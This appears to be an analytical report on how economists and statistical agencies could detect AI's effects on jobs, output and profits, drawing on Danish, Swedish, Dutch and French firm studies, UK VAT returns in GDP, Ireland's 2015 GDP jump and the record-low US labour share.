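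*Same Storm, Different Boats*, a Swedish study by Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, instead compares jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same employer. It uses the monthly declarations that employers file for every employee, and has no data on whether the employer used AI. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs had fallen 5.5 per cent relative to other jobs, while employment of people over 50 had risen 1.3 per cent. The gap was close to zero when ChatGPT appeared and widened later, as it would if AI were the cause. However, the groups were not moving exactly in parallel before ChatGPT, and a Finnish study with the same design found no such fall. The Swedish and Danish results can both be right if employers with and without a chatbot policy reduced junior hiring in exposed jobs by similar amounts.

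The Danish study is also limited by its company accounts, which end in 2022, so it cannot show whether the time saved became profit. Its job register covers employees but not the self-employed. Statistics Denmark updates the register continuously, but the December 2024 figures appeared 15 months later, in a March 2026 paper, and they cover only the first two years of chatbots.

### Surveys of firms

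*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) uses survey answers from firms instead of workers. Statistics Denmark surveyed private firms with at least five employees in the summer of 2023 and again in the autumn of 2024. It received 2,326 responses to the first survey and 1,907 to the second, about a fifth of the firms it approached each time. The team linked the answers to registers of firms and their employees. In the registers, responding firms had 90 employees on average, compared with 36 for all such firms, so the team gave small firms more weight.

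The registers describe each firm's workforce in 2022, before the surveys, so the study shows which kinds of firms adopt AI, not what happened to them afterwards. Large and highly digitised firms adopted more of every type of AI. Firms with many science and engineering graduates tended to adopt machine learning and similar systems, while firms with many graduates in other subjects tended to adopt generative AI.

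Pulito and colleagues also tested the AI exposure scores that most American studies use in place of data on actual adoption. Scores based on expert assessments of what AI can do predicted firms' adoption better than scores based on patents or on language models. The main score in the American payroll study is based on language models. It may better predict chatbot use, because the Danish team's main definition of adoption covers machine learning, image recognition and similar tools.

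Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, reached a result that conflicts with Humlum and Vestergaard's. In *Prompting Change*, they linked three years of another survey, on firms' use of information technology, to the same monthly job register, covering about 4,000 firms and 800,000 workers. They compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did. After two years, adopters' employment was about 8 per cent below its earlier trend relative to the non-adopters, and average hourly pay was unchanged. Most of the shortfall was among under-30s and highly educated people, and it came from less hiring rather than more departures.

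Both studies cover the two years after early 2023, so the period does not explain the conflict, but the definition of adoption might. Many of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 had probably started doing so only recently, whereas the central bank's adopters had used AI for up to two years. The bank's survey also covers all kinds of AI, and its employment figures cover all of a firm's staff.

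Another possible cause of the shortfall is that Bonin and colleagues subtracted each firm's pre-2023 growth trend. Suppose adopters had been growing by 5 per cent a year and non-adopters by 1 per cent, and after 2023 both grew by 1 per cent because a boom had ended. Two years later the adopters would be about 7.5 per cent below trend and the non-adopters exactly on it, even if AI had done nothing. With the trends removed, the two groups moved in parallel before 2023, but removing trends largely guarantees that. When the team reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters more closely, the shortfall grew to about 14 per cent. That makes a chance difference between the groups less likely, but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

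### Adopters and their rivals

Bonin and colleagues found no visible effect on total employment, because firms without AI grew. A gap between adopters and rivals does not reveal what happened to the total. Suppose two competing firms employ 100 people each, and one adopts a new technology:

| What happens | Adopter's staff | Rival's staff | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter cuts jobs, rival unaffected | 92 | 100 | −8 | 192 |
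| Adopter cuts jobs, rival hires the same number | 96 | 104 | −8 | 200 |
| Adopter grows by taking the rival's customers | 104 | 90 | +14 | 194 |

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) searched four kinds of record for French manufacturing firms that bought industrial robots between 2010 and 2015: customs declarations, robot suppliers' client lists, a survey by the Ministry of Industry, and tax files showing which firms had claimed an accelerated depreciation allowance for robots. The 598 adopters they found were only 1 per cent of the 55,390 firms but employed 20 per cent of the workers.

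Over the five years, value added grew about 20 per cent more at the adopters than at similar firms, and hours worked grew 10.9 per cent more. The adopters' labour share fell by 4.3 percentage points. Someone who looked only at these firms would conclude that robots create jobs.

To measure the effect on competitors, the team calculated the share of each firm's sales in markets where robot adopters also sold. Many firms sell in several industries, so two firms with the same main business can face different amounts of competition from adopters. A firm's employment fell by 2.5 per cent when its rivals' robot adoption was 10 percentage points higher.

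These estimates imply that in an industry with 1,000 workers, 200 of them at firms that adopt robots, the adopters gain 7 jobs and their competitors lose 39, so industry employment falls by 3.2 per cent. The adopters' gain is small here because the calculation gives large firms more weight, and large adopters grew less than small ones. The fall in competitors' employment is statistically significant, but the fall in their value added is not. The calculation leaves out jobs that cheaper manufactured goods may have created in other industries.

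AI adopters may not take business from their rivals as robot adopters did. In the central bank's Danish data, the AI adopters shrank relative to their trend and the other firms grew. Both cases show that researchers need data on the whole industry as well as on adopters to tell whether a technology reduces employment.

### Automation costs in Dutch accounts

A Dutch study, *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020), avoided the comparison with non-adopters. Dutch firms record automation costs, meaning payments to outside suppliers of automation services, as a separate item in their profit and loss accounts, and Statistics Netherlands asks about these costs in a compulsory annual survey. The study linked the survey answers to workers' pay and benefit records, covering 35,567 firms in all private industries except finance between 2000 and 2016.

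Automation costs averaged 0.44 per cent of a firm's other costs, but tended to come in bursts. The team counted a firm as automating in any year when that percentage was at least three times its average in the firm's other years. By that test, 10,422 firms automated at least once.

Employment grew about 2 per cent a year faster at firms that automated at some point than at firms that never did. Automation did not necessarily cause this faster growth. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) report in *Firm-Level Automation* that employment growth slowed markedly around the year of automation. To isolate the effect of automation, they compared workers at a firm that had just automated with workers at firms that would automate five or more years later, so that both groups worked for the kind of firm that automates and only the timing differed.

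The team followed people who had worked at their firm for at least three years. Four years after automation, 12.5 per cent of those still at an automating firm left within the year, against 8.8 per cent in the comparison group. Over five years the average worker lost 10 per cent of a year's earnings, or about €4,000, mostly by spending more time out of work. Unemployment and other benefits replaced only about 15 per cent of this. In the final version, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) put the loss at 9 per cent. They found no such losses when firms invested in computers.

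The Dutch losses built up gradually. After one year they were about 1 per cent of annual pay, which is within the margin of error of the Danish chatbot study. Two years of Danish data therefore cannot rule out a similarly slow effect. The Dutch study also took much longer to appear, since its data ended in 2016 and the journal published it in 2025.

### Why customs codes miss software

Customs records are useful for tracking robots because a robot is a physical object with its own product code. When a factory imports one, the customs declaration records the buyer, date and price. However, customs data identified only 275 of the 598 French adopters, according to the online appendix to Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo's study. A factory that buys its robot from a French dealer does not import it itself, so researchers needed suppliers' lists and tax files to find such factories.

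The Dutch team could compare customs records with company accounts directly, because it had both for many of the same firms. The table shows each as a percentage of firms' total costs, on average:

| Industry | Automation costs in the accounts | Imports of automated machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Transport and storage | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Wholesale and retail | 0.30 | 0.06 |
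| Information and communication | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The two industries that spent the largest share on automation imported almost no machinery, and they are among those where people now use AI most. Someone looking for automation in customs data would have found it in factories and warehouses but missed it in offices.

An AI subscription leaves even less evidence than the Dutch automation services did. It doesn't pass through customs, and a firm that rents software has no machine to depreciate. Looking for bursts of spending also works poorly, because a firm can start with a few accounts and add more each month. For example, if a firm with 100 staff and yearly costs of €10 million bought everyone a subscription at €25 a month, it would spend €30,000 a year, or 0.3 per cent of its costs. That is less than an ordinary year's automation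 spending in most of the industries in the table. Many firms pay nothing extra, because their existing office software includes an AI assistant or their staff use free accounts. Larger projects, where an outside company builds an AI system for one client, would probably still show up in the Dutch accounts, though mixed with other automation.

VAT invoices could in principle identify the firms that pay AI suppliers, but not staff who use free accounts. Researchers still have to survey those workers, as Humlum and Vestergaard did.

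## VAT returns in British GDP

A British business adds VAT, usually at 20 per cent, to its prices, subtracts the VAT that its suppliers charged, and pays HMRC the difference. Its VAT return has nine boxes, none of which names the customers, suppliers or products on the underlying invoices. Statisticians mostly want box 6, the total value of sales, and box 7, the total value of purchases, both excluding VAT. The ONS uses only the sales figures in its GDP estimates, and only for smaller firms, even though box 6 minus box 7 is close to value added.

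### From the return to GDP

The ONS had already used VAT data in the 1990s to check its surveys of service industries, but it gradually stopped because the data came late and grouped firms into industries differently from the national accounts. Taxi operation was the last industry to rely on VAT data, and it moved to a survey in 2009, according to the ONS.

The ONS began using VAT data in GDP again in December 2017, with the sales of 630,000 businesses. By then it could work with individual returns. It matches more than 99 per cent of them to its business register by VAT registration number and gives each firm the same industry code as in its surveys, which solved the classification problem.

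Quarterly returns don't show when within the quarter sales took place, so the ONS next splits them into months using seasonal patterns from its own monthly survey. Suppose a firm files sales of 300 for February to April, and firms of its size and industry usually make 30, 33 and 37 per cent of the quarter's sales in those three months. The ONS then records monthly sales of 90, 99 and 111.

The ONS cleans VAT returns mostly automatically. If a return is about a thousandth of the previous one, the ONS assumes that the firm filed in thousands of pounds and multiplies by 1,000. If a firm files the same figure four times in a row, the ONS assumes that it divided a yearly total by four, and adjusts the quarterly pattern to match similar firms. Staff also correct about 50 returns a month by hand, in data covering 750,000 businesses, according to an ONS quality report. They can't ring these firms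 to ask what happened, as they do with survey respondents. If AI enabled a translation agency to double its sales, the ONS would have the new figure but wouldn't know why it had changed.

VAT returns improve coverage of small firms. In the parts of the economy where the ONS first used VAT data, the monthly surveys had about 6,100 replies in June 2017, and the VAT system had 632,000. Large firms, usually those with 100 or more employees, stay in the survey because it is faster and because many of them belong to corporate groups that file one VAT return for several businesses. For small firms, the ONS uses only the growth rate from VAT data, because the level of VAT sales differs from the survey's for reasons the ONS had not fully explained.

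VAT data therefore affect a modest part of GDP. They contribute 14.3 per cent of the construction index, 12.5 per cent of the production index and 6.3 per cent of the services index, according to the quality report. The report also gives 14.4 per cent for GDP as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figures for its parts. So the returns matter least in services, where most office work takes place. They supply GDP with data on small firms, which adopted AI less often than large ones in the Danish surveys.

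### Six months from sale to GDP

When the ONS designed the system, businesses reported only 22 per cent of UK VAT turnover monthly, against more than 90 per cent in Finland. Most British firms file quarterly, and their quarters end in different months. A return is due one month and seven days after the period ends, and on the first working day of each month HMRC sends the ONS the returns it has recently received. For sales made between January and March 2026, this gives the following timetable:

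| Returns covering January to March 2026 | Share of VAT turnover | Last deadline | Reaches the ONS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 22% | 7 May | Early June |
| Quarters ending in March | 56% | 7 May | Early June |
| Quarters ending in January and April | 11% | 7 June | Early July |
| Quarters ending in February and May | 11% | 7 July | Early August |

The ONS could have 78 per cent of the turnover reported on VAT returns two months after a quarter ends, but it needs another two months to get the rest. The data then wait almost two more months because the ONS adds them to GDP only when it publishes the quarterly national accounts. The January to March data went in on 30 September 2026, six months after the quarter ended, according to the ONS's *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026). The delay was about as long in December 2017, when the newest VAT data in GDP were for April to June.

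If British firms filed as Finnish firms do, nearly all turnover would be in the first row. Finland has based monthly sales indices on tax returns since 1999.

Britain's first GDP estimate for a quarter contains no VAT data for that quarter. It relies on quick surveys, such as the monthly survey of over 34,000 businesses described in ONS's *Managing the trade-off between timeliness and accuracy in producing our best estimates* (2026).

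### The flash index

The ONS also publishes a faster figure, separate from GDP. It uses only returns that monthly filers submit in the first five working days after the month ends, according to the ONS's *All data related to Economic activity and social change in the UK* (2026). *Economic activity and social change in the UK, real-time indicators methodology* (2026) gives the window as seven calendar days, which is normally the same period. The ONS published the October 2026 figures on 19 November.

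The Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses VAT returns to calculate a diffusion index, which counts firms instead of adding up their sales. In each industry, the ONS subtracts the number of firms whose turnover fell from the number whose turnover rose, and divides by the total number of firms. It then weights the industries by their share of the economy. In October 2026, the ONS reported that the share of firms with falling turnover was one percentage point higher than the share with rising turnover. The index had dropped four points since September but was still within its normal range.

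Counting firms is a poor way to detect gains that go to only a few of them. Suppose ten translation agencies each have sales of 100. One adopts AI and its sales rise to 150, while sales at the other nine fall to 99. Total sales rise by about 4 per cent, but the index, which is the share of firms with rising sales minus the share with falling sales, is (1 − 9) ÷ 10, or −0.8, which looks like a deep recession. The index also isn't adjusted for inflation, so it rises if firms raise their prices.

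Monthly filers are also unusual. The research paper behind the index, ONS's *Faster indicators of UK economic activity*, found that about 80 per cent of them were claiming refunds, compared with 20 per cent of quarterly filers. Many probably sell zero-rated goods such as food, so they charge customers no VAT but reclaim it on their purchases, and filing monthly gets them the refund sooner. Farms, wholesalers, retailers and builders dominated the monthly returns. Weighting by industry now prevents farms from overwhelming the total, but a small and atypical set of service firms still represents all services.

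The best evidence for the method comes from the financial crisis. In July 2008, an index for April to June would have shown a steep fall, five months before official figures first recorded a drop in GDP in current prices. However, that test used a quarterly index, which includes several hundred thousand quarterly filers that the present flash index leaves out. The quarterly index also gave a false alarm in 2015, when farm prices fell but GDP did not. It predicted growth badly in good times, which is when an AI boom would have to show up. ONS found a lot of scatter between the index and GDP growth whenever both were positive.

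### What the return shows when a firm buys AI

The hypothetical firm from the first section has sales of 100 and purchases of 40, and then buys an AI service for 10. Its VAT return depends on where the seller is. Under HMRC's reverse charge rules, the buyer of a service from abroad accounts for the VAT as though it had sold the service to itself, and enters the cost in box 6 as well as box 7.

| Entry on the return | Before | British AI subscription | Foreign AI subscription | Lasting licence from a British seller |
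|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1: VAT on sales | 20 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Box 4: VAT reclaimed | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Box 5: VAT paid to HMRC | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Box 6: total sales | 100 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Box 7: total purchases | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Box 6 minus box 7 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Correct value added | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

The return gives the right value added only if the firm subscribes to a British service. With a foreign subscription, the purchase cancels itself out and value added appears unchanged. With a lasting licence, which counts as investment, value added appears to fall when it did not, because box 7 combines investment with other purchases. The return also omits the seller's country, so nobody can tell from it which of these cases applies.

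Early GDP estimates assume that value added stays in a fixed proportion to sales, so they would still put this firm's value added at 60. If the subscription is foreign and the ONS uses box 6 as filed, the firm's sales appear to grow by 10 per cent and the estimate becomes 66. None of the cleaning rules the ONS published in 2017 removes the extra 10. The distortion is probably small so far, since subscriptions are a small part of most firms' costs and the ONS takes large firms' sales from its survey. But it makes a small firm's sales appear to rise as the firm spends more on foreign AI.

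Barrand, Daniel and colleagues, who worked at the ONS, concluded that the assumption of a fixed proportion may have failed in the pandemic. They compared firms' sales and purchases (boxes 6 and 7 of the VAT return) during the first lockdown. The share of firms whose purchases exceeded their sales rose from 15.5 to 19.8 per cent in a year, and in services from 13.5 to 18.9 per cent. Replacing staff with bought-in AI would also break the assumption, but slowly, so the change would be much harder to notice than the effect of a lockdown.

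Corporate groups raise a different problem because several companies can register together and file one return. The return omits sales between them, so it does not show the sales of an AI subsidiary that serves only its own group. The ONS divides the remaining sales among the companies in proportion to their number of employees. Suppose a software company and a call centre, each with 50 staff, form a group with sales of 100. The ONS allocates 50 to each. The call centre then replaces 25 people with AI while the group's sales stay the same. Once the business register includes the job cuts, the ONS allocates 67 to the software company and 33 to the call centre. Sales per worker appear to have risen by a third in both, although nothing changed at the software company. The ONS acknowledges that the method does not suit every industry, and this is one of the main reasons it does not use VAT data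 for large firms.

Some sectors are largely missing from VAT returns. Most financial services, insurance, health care and education are exempt from VAT, and a business that makes only exempt sales can't register. A bank with some taxable sales does file returns, but they don't record the margin between its lending and deposit rates, which accounts for much of its output in the national accounts. Small businesses can also choose a flat-rate scheme and leave most purchases off the return. About 19 per cent of VAT traders used the scheme at its peak in 2015–16. A freelance designer in the scheme who subscribed to a British AI tool would still report no purchases.

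### Testing the returns against a business survey

*Aggregate productivity VAT* (Black, 2025) helps gauge how much these problems matter in total. Russell Black, an economist at King's College London and the Department for Business and Trade, estimated value added from 194 million returns filed over two decades. He compared the results with the ONS's Annual Business Survey, which collects data on purchases from about 50,000 firms a year in the detail the national accounts need. The comparison leaves out finance, government, health, the arts and some other services.

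To account for investment, Black deducted part of each firm's purchases as capital spending, set aside any month in which purchases jumped far above the firm's norm, and smoothed the rest with the ratio of sales to purchases over 18 months. This works well when a firm buys a new machine, but it is slow to reflect a lasting change. If the 18 months run up to the present, then nine months after the purchase the firm with a British AI subscription would still show value added of about 55, and it would reach 50 only after 18 months.

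Value added from the returns came out about 10 per cent too low, because recorded purchases, which reduce a firm's tax, were too high. Over long periods, though, growth in the returns was close to growth in the survey:

| Growth in value added, in current prices | 2011–19 | 2019–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT returns | 44.0% | 25.6% | 5.8% |
| Annual Business Survey | 45.3% | 23.9% | – |
| National accounts | 40.8% | 19.1% | 3.8% |

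A small error in purchases is enough to explain the last column, which might otherwise look like an early sign of a boom that the official figures had missed. In the returns, sales grew by 3.9 per cent and purchases by 3.1 per cent that year, and purchases were about 70 per cent of sales. For initial sales of 100, value added therefore grew from 30 to 31.7, or by 5.8 per cent. If reported purchases had also grown by 3.9 per cent, less than one percentage point more, value added would have grown by 3.9 per cent and the gap would have almost vanished. Black called for more scrutiny of the 2024 figures, and the national accounts figure was not final either.

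The returns are much less reliable for single firms. Among firms with 10 to 49 workers, sales in the two sources agreed to within 5 per cent in about half of cases where both covered the same months. Growth in value added agreed far less often. Black measured the disagreement by dividing the gap between two growth rates by their average, so growth rates of 5 and 10 per cent differ by 67 per cent. On this measure, about 39 per cent of some 230,000 comparisons agreed to within 20 per cent, and 34 per cent were more than 50 per cent apart. The errors went in both directions about equally, so they largely cancel out in totals. But a study like the Danish ones, which compared a few thousand AI adopters with similar firms, would have to detect a small effect among very large errors.

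VAT returns linked to job numbers can separate improvement inside firms from the closure of weak ones, which payroll counts could not do. In Black's data, improvement inside surviving firms contributed 0.77 percentage points to growth in output per job in 2019–24, compared with −0.10 on average in the 2010s. This is what one would expect if firms were using AI to produce more with the same staff, but something else probably started the improvement. The contribution was even larger in 2018–23, at 1.19 points, and few British firms had begun to use generative AI seriously by the end of that period.

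### Invoices, bank payments and company cards

Tax authorities in some countries collect much more than totals. Belgian firms file a yearly list of their business customers and how much they sold to each. Firms in Italy and Chile send electronic invoices through the tax authority, and these describe what was sold. Economists have used such records to map which firms supply which others. No published study appears to have used them to trace purchases of AI.

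Researchers should be able to trace some AI purchases through tax records. With Italian or Chilean invoices, a researcher could search the descriptions for AI product names and then follow the buyers' sales and payrolls. The Belgian lists would show payments to a known AI company only if it was registered in Belgium, and they do not record what the customer bought. None of these records would help much when AI is sold as part of a larger package, such as office software with a built-in assistant, because the invoice may show one price for everything.

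Britain has no such invoice data, but the ONS has data on bank payments. It publishes detailed monthly figures for the value of payments from one industry to another. In November 2026 the ONS used them to show that payments from housebuilders to electricians, plumbers and other finishing trades had fallen by 11 per cent in a year. Within about three weeks of a month's end, the same data could show a rise in law firms' payments to software companies. But the data leave out card payments, which many firms use for subscriptions, the industry codes contain errors, and a payment to a software company may not be for AI.

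Private companies hold more detailed records. The ONS already uses invoices from Xero, an accounting service with over a million small business subscribers in the UK, and card spending from Revolut, whose customers are younger and more urban than average. It measures sales growth in the Xero data only among firms that were also operating a year earlier, so that new subscribers do not look like growth. The invoices cover sales and the card data cover consumer spending, so neither shows what businesses spend on AI.

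Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, can see the name of each seller, which VAT returns do not record. It can therefore identify payments to AI companies, and it publishes a monthly index of the share of its customers that pay for AI products. But the sample consists of firms that chose Ramp, which lean towards technology and are probably quicker than most to try new software. In the late summer of 2025 the index stood at about 44 per cent, while a Census Bureau survey found that roughly a tenth of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services. Part of the gap arises because Ramp measures payment rather than use, and a firm can pay for a subscription that hardly anyone uses. Ramp also misses free accounts and AI bundled into other software, so its figure could understate AI use among its own customers and still greatly overstate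 it for the country.

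## Corporate profits and the labour share, from Ireland in 2015 to the US today

If firms replace staff with AI, part of what they used to pay in wages should become profit. A rising profit share of value added, or a falling labour share, might therefore be an early sign of AI's effect on the economy. But other things also affect these figures. Irish profits and GDP jumped in 2015 because a few multinationals had moved assets there on paper. The US labour share is now at a record low, but it began falling two decades before ChatGPT.

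### Why replacing workers should raise profits

The argument holds only if AI does work that employees used to do, rather than just helping them with it, and costs less than they did. It also requires that competitors don't force the firm to cut its prices by the amount it saves, and that the AI supplier doesn't charge so much that it takes the saving. For the country's labour share to fall, wages elsewhere must also not rise enough to make up the difference.

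The hypothetical firm from the first section has sales of 100, purchases of 40 and wages of 45. It replaces workers who earned 20 with an AI service that costs 10, saving 10. Suppose the AI supplier pays 2 in wages and keeps the other 8 to cover its computers and its profit. The labour share below covers the firm and any domestic supplier. The last column also includes the dismissed workers, assuming they move to new jobs where they produce 20 and earn all of it. Profit is before depreciation, the loss in value of equipment and software as they age.

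| Who gets the saving | Firm's profit | Domestic AI supplier's profit | Labour share, workers idle | Labour share, workers re-employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 15 | – | 75% | – |
| The firm | 25 | 8 | 45% | 59% |
| Buyers, through prices 10 lower | 15 | 8 | 54% | 67% |
| A domestic supplier that charges 20 | 15 | 18 | 45% | 59% |
| A foreign supplier that charges 20 | 15 | – | 63% | 75% |

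When competition passes the saving to buyers, the firm's profit does not change, but the labour share still falls because the supplier's computers now do work that people did. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this case. The model assumes perfect competition, so no firm earns more than a normal return on its capital, and that everyone who loses a task finds other work. Even so, in the model, each percentage point of tasks that moves from people to machines lowers the labour share of that part of the economy by one percentage point.

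That one-for-one result depends on buyers spending the same share of their money on a task however cheap it becomes. If they spent a smaller share on a task as it became cheaper, the labour share would fall by less. New tasks for people would also offset part of the fall, and AI that only helps workers would not necessarily lower the labour share.

The last row matters for countries without large AI companies. Once the dismissed workers have new jobs, the domestic profit and labour share are the same as before, because the whole gain has gone abroad.

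### Ireland's 26 per cent growth

In March 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office estimated in its *Quarterly National Accounts* (2016) that the economy had grown by 7.8 per cent in 2015. In July it raised the figure to 26.3 per cent. Its press statement, *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), listed much smaller increases in employment (2.6 per cent) and consumer spending (4.5 per cent). The office attributes the jump to the global activities of a very small number of companies.

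Several very large companies moved their entire balance sheets to Ireland in 2015, according to Michael Connolly's *Global Production and Economic Globalization* (Connolly, 2017). The assets they moved, mostly intellectual property such as patents, account for most of a €300 billion rise in Ireland's capital stock. Connolly thinks the companies were probably responding to new international rules against tax avoidance, which encouraged them to hold intellectual property where they reported their profits. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) also describes multinationals moving such assets partly to reduce their worldwide tax.

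National accounts assign production to the country of the owner, even if a contractor makes the goods elsewhere. Suppose an Irish company pays a factory in Asia 30 to make medicines and sells them in America for 100. Ireland records exports of 100 and imports of 30. If a sister company in a tax haven owns the patent and charges a royalty of 60, the sales add only 10 to Ireland's GDP. If the patent moves to Ireland, the royalty disappears and the sales add 70, though nobody in Ireland does anything different. Ireland's trade surplus doubled from €35 billion to €70 billion between 2014 and 2015.

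Leased assets work in a similar way. According to AJOT's *Ireland's economy grows 26% as U.S. companies chase lower taxes*, an entire aircraft-leasing firm moved to Ireland that year. The rent an airline pays for an Irish-owned plane counts as an Irish export wherever the plane flies.

Very little of the extra GDP was income for people in Ireland:

| € billion, current prices | 2014 | 2015 | Change |
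|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 193.2 | 255.8 | +62.7 |
| Depreciation | 30.9 | 61.6 | +30.7 |
| Net income paid abroad | 29.7 | 53.2 | +23.5 |
| Net national income | 130.9 | 139.2 | +8.3 |

Khder et al. likewise found no similar increase in jobs or physical capital. The inflated GDP still affected policy. *Significant GNP increase in 2015* (2016), from the Irish government's news service MerrionStreet, reported that the finance ministry had cut its estimate of that year's public debt from 88 to 80 per cent of GDP.

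Economists often use gross national income (GNI) for countries like Ireland because it leaves out profits that belong to foreign owners. Irish GNI was still distorted in 2015, when it rose by 24.1 per cent. Companies calculate profit after depreciation, so subtracting foreign owners' profits leaves the depreciation on their assets in GNI. An expert group chaired by the governor of Ireland's central bank proposed modified GNI (GNI*), which also leaves out depreciation on the relocated assets and the effect of foreign companies that had moved only their headquarters to Ireland. The statistics office began publishing it in mid-2017.

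### A model that moves on paper

An AI company's main asset is a trained model, which it can transfer to a foreign subsidiary by contract. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that AI is harder to tax than physical machines because it is intangible, mobile and built into many other services.

Suppose a company's AI model earns €10 billion a year in fees from around the world, is worth €20 billion and loses its value evenly over four years. The company moves it to a small country. Ignoring tax and running costs, the country's GDP rises by €10 billion. Depreciation is €5 billion and the other €5 billion is profit for the foreign owners, so GNI rises by €5 billion and GNI* does not change. If the model lasted only two years, depreciation would be €10 billion and GNI would rise by the full €10 billion. AI models go out of date quickly, so GNI would be an especially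 poor correction for them.

If a multinational moves enough profit into a country, the country's labour share can fall from 50 to about 45 per cent. AI replacing a tenth of the workforce's labour would have the same effect, but here nobody has lost a job. The company's home country may have lower GDP and a higher labour share as a result. Employment and GNI*, Ireland's modified measure of national income, help to distinguish profit shifting from automation. Detailed industry figures may not, because statistical agencies must keep individual companies' data confidential. Ireland's statistics office withheld so much detail for this reason that users found the 2015 figures harder to understand.

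Shifted profits can also distort estimates of automation. Bastani and colleagues use each country's labour share to estimate how automated it already is, and Ireland comes out as highly automated. They acknowledge that Ireland's result partly reflects profit shifting.

### The record low in the US labour share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the US labour share for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. The share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports a share of 52.7 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

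The figures for individual quarters of 2026 have moved a good deal:

| Quarter of 2026 | First figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.1% | 53.7%, then about 54.0% |
| Second | 52.8% | about 53.4% |
| Third | 53.0% | 52.7% |

The first figures come from Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, and from two Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) and the November release of *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure of 53.7 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The two approximate figures are calculated from the indices of labour costs and prices in the November release, which followed a yearly update of the national accounts. These indices also imply that the share has fallen by about 1.2 points in a year, from about 53.9 per cent. Single revisions have changed the share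 by as much as half that amount.

The change in the labour share is roughly the growth in hourly pay minus the growth in productivity and in the prices of what businesses produce. In the November figures, hourly pay rose by 4.5 per cent over the year, productivity by 2.1 and prices by 4.1, so the share fell by about 1.7 per cent, or 0.9 percentage points. In 2025 productivity grew slightly faster, at 2.3 per cent, but prices rose by only 2.4 per cent and the share hardly moved. The recent fall therefore came mostly from faster price growth that pay did not match. AI that replaced workers should raise productivity growth, but productivity growth in the November figures was close to its average of 2.2 per cent since 1947, and the December revision raised it only to 2.4. If pay catches up with prices, part of the fall will reverse.

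The model by Bastani and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on AI's role. In its European Union version, moving one per cent of private-sector tasks to machines eventually raises output by about 2 per cent. If AI had caused the whole 1.2-point fall in the US labour share, it would have added about 2.4 per cent to output, matching all of that year's productivity growth. AI could therefore explain the whole fall only if nothing else had raised productivity. The limit is loose because firms need time to install new capital, so some of the output gain might come later.

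The labour share also began falling too early for AI to explain most of the decline. In the same BLS indices, it was about 56.5 per cent in 2017 and 54.5 per cent in 2024, so about half of the decline since 2017 came before 2025. Few firms had made much use of generative AI by then.

### Self-employment, depreciation and sector mix

A second measure is also at a record low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, and projects that 2026 will be the first year since 1929 with a share below half. This measure covers the whole economy except what the self-employed earn from their work. If a newspaper dismisses a translator who then does the same work as a freelancer for the same money, the share falls even though a worker still receives the income.

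BLS instead assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector, so its estimate of the labour share would not change in this case. But if AI competition halved the freelancer's rates, BLS would still count the old hourly pay and overstate the labour share.

Non-financial corporations, which account for about half of GDP, have no self-employed owners, so their figures avoid this problem. BLS splits the price of each unit they produce into labour costs, other costs and profits. The other costs are mainly depreciation, interest and taxes such as import tariffs.

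| Change per unit of output | 2025 | Year to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +2.6% | +3.8% |
| Labour costs | +1.9% | +0.8% |
| Other costs | +6.7% | +2.2% |
| Profits | −0.8% | +15.9% |

The labour share fell in both periods, so self-employment can't explain the decline. In 2025, however, the share that labour lost went to depreciation, interest and taxes, while profits per unit fell. The steep rise in US tariffs that year probably explains part of the increase in these costs. Depreciation affects the labour share because the share is measured against output before depreciation. For example, a firm might have value added of 100, pay wages of 55 and lose 15 to depreciation. If it buys short-lived servers that add 5 to both output and depreciation, its labour share falls from 55 to 52 per cent, but wages are still 65 per cent of output after depreciation.

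The 2026 figures look more like what the theory predicts. In the year to the third quarter, profits per unit rose by 18.7 per cent, labour costs per unit fell by 0.8 per cent, and productivity rose by 5.0 per cent. This is the strongest sign of AI in the US profit data, but it may be partly an error. BLS measures the output of these corporations from their incomes, so an overestimate of profits also raises measured productivity. Their output grew by about 5.7 per cent, while the output of all nonfarm businesses grew by 2.6 per cent. For both figures to be right, the output of the remaining businesses, mainly banks, insurers and unincorporated firms, must have shrunk by nearly 4 per cent during a period of steady growth. Later revisions will probably narrow the gap. The September 2026 update lowered the corporations' 2025 productivity growth from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent.

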